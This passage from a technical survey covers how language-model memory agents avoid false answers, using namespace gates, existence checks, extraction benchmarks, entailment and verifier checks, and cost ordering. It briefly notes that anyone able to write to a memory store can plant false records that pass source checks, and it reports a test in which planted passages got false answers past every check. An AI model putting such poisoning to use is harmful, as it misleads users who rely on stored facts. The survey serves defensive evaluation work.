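In the searches that found at least 80 percent of the evidence, the average share of records from the wrong namespace fell from 8.4 percent to zero. This drop also follows from the labels being complete and correct. When Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, the restricted search lost its consistent advantage once 20 percent of them were missing, were swapped, or wrongly excluded valid records. Labels that wrongly let records in harmed the search for evidence less, but when half the labels were corrupted, 16.7 percent of the content came from the wrong namespace.

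Language models did poorly at the same job without labels. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash judge from the text alone whether each record was admissible. On 72 cases, the models' AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.52, and they rejected 5.9 and 2.0 percent of the records needed to answer, above the 1 percent limit the researchers had set. Held to that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no setting of Gemini 3.6 Flash met it. The sample is small, but the market example suggests that a stronger model might not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that decides the case.

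Namespaces don't prevent misattribution within one user's store. The memories about Maria, Daniel and both Alexes belong to the same user, so a question about Nora Brooks would still retrieve Maria's allergy. After using the namespace to select which user's memory to search, the agent still needs the existence check to determine whether that memory contains anything about Nora.

### What an empty lookup proves

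Even with the right namespace, only 31.1 percent of Wang and colleagues' searches found at least 80 percent of the required evidence. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a record doesn't exist. An exact index lookup that finds no entry is better evidence, but it shows that the user never mentioned something only if the index is complete.

Database researchers treat a missing fact as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. A third option is to treat only some parts of the data as complete. If the user keeps every meeting in one calendar, an empty Friday means the user has no meetings that day. But if the notes on Maria don't mention a nut allergy, that doesn't mean nuts are safe for her.

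*ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models apply these assumptions correctly. When an agent used several sources, models sometimes failed to conclude that a fact was false when a complete source omitted it, and sometimes treated a fact as false because an incomplete source didn't mention it. An existence check should therefore return only "no record found", without any claim about the world, unless a developer has marked that part of the store as complete.

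In *Synthius-Mem*, Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026) argue that if memory is structured, an agent can reliably refuse to answer when a fact is missing from it. Their system extracts facts about a person into six domains, such as biography, work and social circle, and searches those facts instead of the original conversation. Unlike an embedding search, this search can return nothing. They credit this for the system correctly handling 440 of 442 false-premise questions in LoCoMo.

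Their own comparison doesn't isolate that cause. An ordinary embedding search, which always put three conversation sessions into the prompt, handled 95.9 percent of the false-premise questions correctly. That is about 18 errors against 2. The reader model must have declined hundreds of times without the signal of an empty result. Three other differences could explain the remaining gap:

- Synthius-Mem keeps a separate store for each speaker. Many of these questions attribute one speaker's experience to the other, so separate stores remove the misleading record however they organise the facts inside.
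- The two systems used different reader models, GPT-4.1-mini for Synthius-Mem and Gemini 3 Flash for the embedding search.
- LoCoMo has no reference answer for most of these questions, so the scores depend on what the judging model accepts as a refusal.

A fairer test would give the embedding search the same separate stores and reader model as Synthius-Mem. The strongest evidence for Synthius-Mem is that it refused well while still answering 96.7 percent of single-fact questions correctly. The embedding search answered only 40.4 percent correctly, so some of its correct refusals may reflect how little it found.

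The extraction step also deliberately discards passing remarks, such as the name of a restaurant mentioned once, to keep the store small. Accuracy was 98.6 percent on core facts about a person but 57.7 percent on such details. An empty result is therefore much stronger evidence that a core fact was never mentioned than that a passing detail was never mentioned.

Suppose a share p of questions concern things the user did mention, and the store captures a share c of those things. If an exact lookup finds nothing, the probability that the user mentioned the fact anyway is

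p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

With p at 80 percent and Synthius-Mem's accuracy as a rough stand-in for c, this gives 5 percent for core facts and 63 percent for passing details. "I have no record of that restaurant" would be true in either case, but "You never told me about a restaurant" would more likely be false than true.

### Records that were false when written

A successful lookup confirms only that a record exists, so it can't catch a record that was stored incorrectly. If Maria merely dislikes shellfish but the extraction step recorded an allergy, a question about her allergies still passes every step and gets a false answer.

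*HaluMem*, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures how such records arise at each stage. The table shows results for five memory systems on the smaller of its two sets of conversations. Zep's first three figures are missing because it has no way to list what it extracted from a session.

| System | Expected memories stored | Accuracy of stored records | False suggestions stored | Updates made wrongly | Updates missed | Wrong answers |
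|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 48.2% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 22.2% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 0.4% | 52.3% | 21.9% |

The false suggestions are statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it but mentions Linda and Joseph. If a system saves Mark as a friend, it stores the assistant's mistake, and an existence check will find Mark. MemOS stored more of the expected memories than any other system tested, but also more of the false suggestions.

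Most inaccurate records were ones that the benchmark didn't expect a system to store. Mem0's records that matched an expected memory were 86 percent accurate. Based on the totals, its other records, about a third of everything it stored, were only about 14 percent accurate. An index built from such a store would list many attributes that nobody had mentioned.

A memory system that stores less also stores fewer false suggestions, but this isn't useful if it misses most of the memories it should store. On the longer conversations, Mem0 stored only 12 percent of the false suggestions and only 3 percent of the expected memories.

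The rates of wrong updates look low for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues point out that few updates got far enough to go wrong, because the systems had often failed to store the original fact. Among the updates that were not missed, 0.7 percent of MemOS's were wrong, compared with about 7 percent of Supermemory's and 10 percent of Memobase's.

### Filtering records before saving them

A system can also check a record before storing it. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested this in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, using a memory system at Meta that builds a profile from a user's existing content. The extraction model gives each proposed fact a confidence score, and the software saves only the facts that score high enough.

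Owolabi and colleagues checked 4,715 proposed facts about 100 invented users against the source text. The text supported only 77.9 percent of those about values and beliefs, compared with 96.2 percent of the rest. For instance, enjoying an activity doesn't establish that someone holds a principle. Statements about values made up about a fifth of the total but more than half of the unsupported ones, so the researchers tried a confidence threshold for that category alone.

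| Rule | Saved facts with support | Source facts covered (estimate) | Proposed facts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 92.2% | 85.3% | 100% |
| One threshold for all categories | 93.8% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| Threshold for values only | 96.0% | 83.3% | 80.3% |

Compared with a single threshold, a separate threshold for statements about values reduced the unsupported share of saved facts from 6.2 to 4.0 percent and covered more of the source. But it did this by discarding most of the category. Statements about values made up 21.5 percent of proposed facts, and the rule discarded roughly nine in ten of them, or 19.7 percent of all proposed facts. The confidence score did help to pick out the better statements, since support within the category rose from roughly 59 percent at the lowest confidence levels to roughly 90 percent at the highest. But even 90 percent is lower than in the other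 categories, so discarding every statement about values would have reduced the unsupported share slightly further, to 3.8 percent.

The measured level of support also depends on which model is the judge. On a smaller sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84.0 percent of statements about values, and GPT-5 for 62.4 percent. Both found support for about 96 percent of statements in the other categories. A threshold for values wouldn't catch the false claim about Maria's allergy anyway, since an allergy isn't a value or belief.

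Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a different test in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*. It tells developers to compare each statement with its source before saving it, and not to rely on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. For Maria, this means comparing "allergic to shellfish" with the message in which the user said "dislikes". If a false record still gets through, AWS advises flagging everything the agent saved in the same session and warning other agents that may have read it. The guidance gives no measurements of how well these steps work.

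Checks against a source can't show that the source is true. None of the mechanisms that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested could establish that the evidence was true, so anyone who can write to the store can plant a false record that passes these checks.

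## Checking whether the evidence supports the answer

An evidence check compares the retrieved records with the question, and often with a draft answer. It doesn't need the index of names and attributes that an existence check requires. An existence check also runs before the reader model writes anything, so it can't catch a model that receives Alex Chen's current standup time but wrongly answers "9:30".

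Suppose the question is "What is Daniel Brooks allergic to?" The search returns Maria's allergy and Daniel's job, and the reader model drafts the answer "shellfish". Four kinds of check could catch the error, and each has a typical weakness.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency judge | Question and records | Enough to answer, or not | Accepts a related record as an answer |
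| Entailment model | A record, and the draft written as a statement | Probability that the record implies the statement | Overlooks one changed name or number |
| Fixed rules | Draft and records | A list of mismatches | Pass any value that occurs in a record |
| Return to the source | Draft or question, and the original message or image | Confirmed, or not | Fails if the search missed the right source |

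### Asking a model whether the records are enough

A sufficiency judge is a language model that reads the question and the records before the reader model answers. If it decides the records don't contain the answer, the agent withholds the records from the reader model. The judge doesn't write an answer itself, unlike a reader model instructed to decline when unsure.

Deng and Sinchaisri used a model with 7 billion parameters to check whether the evidence supported the answer. It caught 40 of their 60 requests with no stored answer, while the slot gate caught all 60. On 480 answerable requests, it lowered the share of clean prompts from 89.4 to 56.9 percent. Before the model ran, every prompt was either clean or contained a value from the wrong person, so these figures also show that it barely distinguished between the two, withholding about 36 percent of the clean prompts and 49 percent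 of the contaminated ones.

Given 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable requests, the judge would catch about 133 of the unanswerable ones and withhold records for about 300 of the answerable ones. A stronger model would probably do better. The requests were also unfinished messages, which may be harder to judge than plain questions.

The same model did no better at choosing current values from a list of dated records. It reduced the share of prompts containing a superseded value from 80.0 to 38.1 percent, but it also reduced the share containing the current value from 99.8 to 45.4 percent. Retiring each old value when its replacement arrived removed the superseded values without this loss.

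### Reading the model's internal state

The reader model may register that an answer is missing even when it goes on to write one. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for this signal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading the prompt. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model passages with answerable and unanswerable questions, and record its activations just before it responds.
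2. At each layer and position, subtract the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Each difference is a candidate direction.
3. Add each candidate to the model's activations on other examples, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the response "unanswerable".
4. For a new question, take the dot product of the activations and this direction, scaled to length 1.
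5. Classify the question as unanswerable if the result is above a threshold.

They tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on four question-answering datasets. On the dataset used to find the direction, the method detected an average of 83.6 percent of unanswerable questions with Llama and 81.9 percent with Gemma. An ordinary classifier trained on the activations detected 87.0 and 86.4 percent. On datasets not used to build either method, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for the direction method.

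The direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best threshold differed, so Lavi and colleagues reset it with 800 labelled examples from each new dataset, half of them unanswerable. A user's memory store has no such labels, so a developer would have to write unanswerable questions and check that the store doesn't answer them.

This check adds almost no delay, because the model computes the activations anyway. But it needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

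Knowing that a question is answerable also doesn't show that the answer is right. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to produce a fixed refusal. That likelihood separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.918, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.516, about chance. This signal could catch an invented blood type, but not "9:30" in place of "10:45".

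Asking the same question several times didn't help either. On questions with no stored answer, agreement among five sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.39, worse than chance. The model could repeat the same wrong value every time, while its correct refusals varied in wording.

### Testing whether a record implies the answer

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A short answer such as "shellfish" isn't a statement, so the software first has to combine it with the question to get "Daniel Brooks is allergic to shellfish".

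In their Raspberry Pi study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did this with fixed rewriting rules and a small entailment model. Each answer's highest entailment score across the retrieved passages separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the reader model and the number of passages. About a tenth of the correct answers scored below 0.001, so a threshold that kept 90 percent of them had to be close to zero.

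Adding the entailment check to the 7B reader model and score gate raised the system's refusal rate on in-topic unanswerable questions from 84 to 87 percent, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 68 to 61 percent. In the mix of 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, the check would stop 6 more false answers and lose 56 correct ones.

Poor rewriting may explain part of this. For 26 to 35 percent of the answers, the rules used a clumsy fallback template, "The answer to the question ... is ...", and some other statements were ungrammatical. A larger entailment model with better rewriting might perform better.

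A small change to a fact can be especially hard to detect. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis screened updates for silently altered facts, their entailment model scored an AUROC of 0.18 because it classified near-copies with one changed fact as implied by the original.

### Why another person's record looks like support

"Maria Lopez is allergic to shellfish" and "Daniel Brooks is allergic to shellfish" are also near-copies that differ only in the name, so a model that relies on shared words will tend to accept the first as support for the second.

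Checking only whether the answer appears in a retrieved record is weaker still, because "shellfish" does appear in one. In the Raspberry Pi study, the 7B model gave 23 substantive answers to in-topic unanswerable questions, and 22 of them (96 percent) matched the text of a retrieved passage, the same rate as for its correct answers. Deng and Sinchaisri found that a search without a gate often returns another person's value of the requested type, so such matches are common in memory search.

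If the user means Alex Moreno and the draft becomes "Alex's standup is at 10:45", record 2 implies that statement on an ordinary reading. A record that reads "She is allergic to shellfish" gives the check no name to compare. A developer can reduce both problems by writing the full name and attribute into every record and every statement being checked, but the software still has to identify which Alex the user means first.

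### Comparing dates and numbers

Fixed rules can catch simpler errors without another model. In the Raspberry Pi study, for example, the smallest reader model responded to 30 percent of all questions with a citation and no answer. Counting these responses as refusals raised the share of in-topic unanswerable questions it declined from 47 to 86 percent without losing any correct answers. But the rule mainly relabelled broken output, and it can't detect a complete but false answer.

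Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRIX-2.0*, describe a more detailed set of rules, which compare a draft with the evidence that the agent has gathered. A rule fires in any of these cases:

- The draft expresses uncertainty.
- The question asks for a count or a time, and the draft gives none.
- The draft's count disagrees with a count listed in the evidence.
- The draft contains a number or month that occurs in neither the evidence nor the question.
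- Someone in the evidence has a role that doesn't fit the question.
- The question asks how often something happened, and the evidence includes an event that was only planned.
- The question asks what two people or things have in common, which always triggers the check.

The agent then searches once more and rewrites the answer once. This limit keeps the amount of computation predictable, but no rule is applied to the rewritten answer.

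If a model answered "11:00" for Alex Chen's standup, the rule about numbers would flag it, because no record contains that time. "9:30" would pass if record 1 were among the evidence. Maria's invented blood type, "O negative", would probably pass too, because it contains no digits or month. A stricter rule could require every value in a draft to occur in a record. That would catch "O negative" but not "shellfish", and it would also reject correct inferences, such as advice that Maria avoid prawns.

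The rule about uncertainty may turn a correct abstention into a wrong answer. If the agent correctly answers "I have no record of Nora Brooks", the rule makes it search again, and the new results may lead it to answer with Maria's allergy. Huang and colleagues ran LoCoMo without its adversarial questions, so their results don't show how often this happens. They also say they didn't test the check separately, so their 91.4 percent on LoCoMo is a score for the whole system and doesn't show how much the rules contribute.

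### Checking a draft, then rewriting it

Fang and colleagues tested a check that judges the draft and can also replace it. Their starting point is unusual. Extra training has already taught a model the user's facts, so it answers without any records in the prompt. It answers recent questions well, but it invents specific values, such as salaries, for things the user never mentioned. Their repair, called verify-then-regenerate, works as follows:

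1. The trained model drafts an answer from its own parameters.
2. The software searches a text store twice, once with the question and once with the draft.
3. A verifier compares the draft with the records that the draft brought up and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported.
4. A supported draft becomes the answer. Otherwise, the original model, without the extra training, writes a new answer from both sets of records, with their dates.

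On LoCoMo, this raised the score on adversarial questions from 10.6 to 73.1 percent.

| System | Single-hop | Temporal | Multi-hop | Open-domain | Adversarial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, all in the prompt | 69.3% | 61.7% | 33.3% | 32.3% | 3.4% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary memory search | 46.1% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 4.7% | 31.3% |
| Trained model alone | 70.2% | 61.3% | 33.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% | 46.9% |
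| Trained model with verify-then-regenerate | 69.2% | 57.4% | 28.6% | 21.1% | 73.1% | 60.4% |

Fang and colleagues' table shows losses in all four categories that the trained model already answered, from 1.0 point on single-hop questions to 4.9 points on multi-hop ones, although they write that the gain came without hurting those categories. The trade-off is still far better than the entailment check's. In the mix of 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, the trained model would add 125 correct refusals and lose between 8 and 39 correct answers, depending on the kind of question.

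The gain is large because the starting point was very low. None of the systems without the check scored above 12 percent on the adversarial questions, whereas the ordinary embedding search that Gadzhiev and Kislov tested handled about 96 percent of them. A developer whose reader model is already good at declining to answer has much less to gain. Ordinary memory search scored only 4.7 percent with the same underlying model, so giving that model records wasn't enough by itself. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of the prompt for the second answer.

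On *HaluMem*, the check flagged every question with no stored answer, and accuracy on those questions rose from 81.7 to 99.4 percent. On questions about conflicting memories, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 66.1 percent. In a larger version of the test, which repeated the questions many sessions later, the software rewrote 3,434 of 4,428 answers. Rewriting corrected 814 of about 2,110 wrong answers but made 277 of about 1,320 right answers wrong.

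The answers that the verifier kept should have scored the same before and after, but their accuracy rose from 61.8 to 65.6 percent. Scoring noise may therefore also explain some of the smaller changes on LoCoMo.

The verifier also depends on an up-to-date store. If records 1 and 2 are both in the results, even the correct draft "10:45" conflicts with one of them. When the store still held superseded values as separate records, the verifier labelled 36 percent of drafts as conflicting. Merging old values into the current records reduced this to about 1 percent.

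### Going back to the original source

The checks so far rely on stored text, which may be a summary. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) measures what a system gains by looking at the original again. The robot in the study stores camera images of the rooms it has visited, with a written caption for each. When asked to find an object, the robot searches the captions, takes the five best matches, and either picks one or reports that the object is absent.

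The test consisted of 800 searches over images of eight apartments. About 30 percent of the searches were for objects that weren't there. The table compares ways of making the final choice. Specificity is the share of absent objects that the system correctly reported as absent, and recall is the share of present objects that it found.

| Final choice | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the best match | 66.7% | 0% |
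| Language model reads the captions | 76.8% | 8.5% |
| Image detector inspects the five images | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| Language model reads captions and detector results | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Image detector inspects every image, with no search | 72.5% | 67.6% |

The language model that read only captions reported absent objects as present about nine times out of ten, partly because Paul and colleagues instructed it that it could infer objects the captions left out. A kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, for example, could lead it to report dish soap. Such inference also helps it identify objects that are present, because no caption lists everything in a room. A stricter prompt or a stronger model might have done better, but would still have had to work from the same captions.

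Suppose two kitchens have the same caption, which mentions a sink but no soap, and only one of them has soap. Any model that sees just the caption has no basis for giving different answers, so a careful second reading can't tell the kitchens apart. The images can. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(answer; summary) ≤ I(answer; source)

A summary made only from the source can't reveal more about the answer than the source does. Rereading the summary can correct a careless first reading, but it can't restore a detail the summary left out.

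The same applies to the false record about Maria. "Maria Lopez is allergic to shellfish" fully supports the answer "shellfish", so a sufficiency judge, an entailment model and a set of rules should all accept it. Only the original message shows the mistake, so the system has to keep that message and link the record to it. *MIRIX-2.0* keeps such links for the facts in its index, but they lead to records that a language model wrote, so any mistake made in writing those records would remain.

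Looking at more of the source can cause more errors. The image detector did worse on absent objects when it inspected every image, because each extra image was another chance for a false match. Fang and colleagues found a similar effect in text. On *HaluMem* histories short enough to fit in the prompt, the model correctly handled 72.6 percent of questions with no stored answer when it read extracted facts, but only 46.6 percent when it read the whole conversation. On other kinds of question, it did slightly better with the whole conversation. A system should therefore reread only the few messages behind the records it plans to use.

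The check therefore depends on the search. If the right image isn't among the five candidates, the detector will probably report a real object as absent. In a test on a physical robot, the caption search ranked a poster titled "17 Equations" first, while a search that compared images directly missed it in its top 20 results. After the caption search, the detector's recall fell by 17 points on longer descriptions, such as "backpack by the couch". Across the physical test, caption search with re-inspection wrongly reported one of 15 absent objects as present. This is encouraging, but 15 objects are too few to establish a reliable rate.

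### What the checks cost, and in what order to run them

The studies used very different hardware, so the number of model calls is a fairer comparison than the times.

| Check | Extra model calls | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None | Negligible |
| Activation score | None | Reuses the reader model's own computation |
| Sufficiency judge | One | 0.9 seconds |
| Entailment model | One small-model pass per record | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds for three passages on a Raspberry Pi |
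| Rules with one rewrite (*MIRIX-2.0*) | One, only if a rule fires | One extra search |
| Verify-then-regenerate | One short verdict, plus a new answer for 62 percent of *HaluMem* questions | GPU time for answering rose from 1.0 to 1.8 hours |
| Image re-inspection | One detector pass per image | 2 seconds for five images, 3 minutes for all 450 |

Adding a language model to the image check raised recall after the caption search from 63.8 to 78.3 percent, but it lowered specificity from 92.5 to 77.5 percent and increased the delay from about 2 to 10 seconds. The stricter check, without the language model, might be justified for a robot that wastes a long trip on each false report, but perhaps not for one that can quickly look around the room.

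If every check can only reject an answer, their order doesn't affect which answers survive, only the cost. Suppose check A costs c_A and rejects a share r_A of answers, check B costs c_B and rejects a share r_B, and the two reject independently. Running A first is cheaper on average when

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

For example, dividing time by rejection rate gives 0.02 seconds for rules that take a millisecond and reject 5 percent of answers, and 2.25 seconds for a judge that takes 0.9 seconds and rejects 40 percent. The rules should therefore run first, even though they reject far fewer answers.

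This suggests that a memory agent should start with the existence lookup, which can stop a question before any model runs. The agent can then use an activation score or a sufficiency judge before the reader model writes a full answer. Next, it checks the draft against fixed rules. Finally, it returns to the source, a step it can reserve for answers that lead to an action, such as booking a room, or that would do harm if wrong, such as those about Maria's allergy.

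A rewrite changes this reasoning, because the new answer hasn't passed any of the earlier checks. Neither *MIRIX-2.0* nor verify-then-regenerate tests its second answer. Running the fixed rules again would take almost no compute, and if the new answer also fails, the agent can abstain instead of starting another search.

Added checks can also reject good answers, and the losses add up. In the Raspberry Pi study, with the rule for empty answers, the score gate and the entailment check all in place, the 7B model declined 87 percent of in-topic unanswerable questions, up from 71 percent, but its share of correct answers fell from 75 to 61 percent. Only the rule for empty answers rejected no correct answers. A developer should therefore measure what each new check adds to the ones already running, not how well it does alone.

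Checks that read the same records also tend to fail together. In the study's test with planted passages, 13 of the 3B model's 14 false answers passed the score gate, a check for matching text and the entailment check. The entailment model gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.92 because the passages did imply them. Once a system has a few checks on the retrieved text, adding another is likely to help less than adding one that uses different information, such as the person's identity or the original message.
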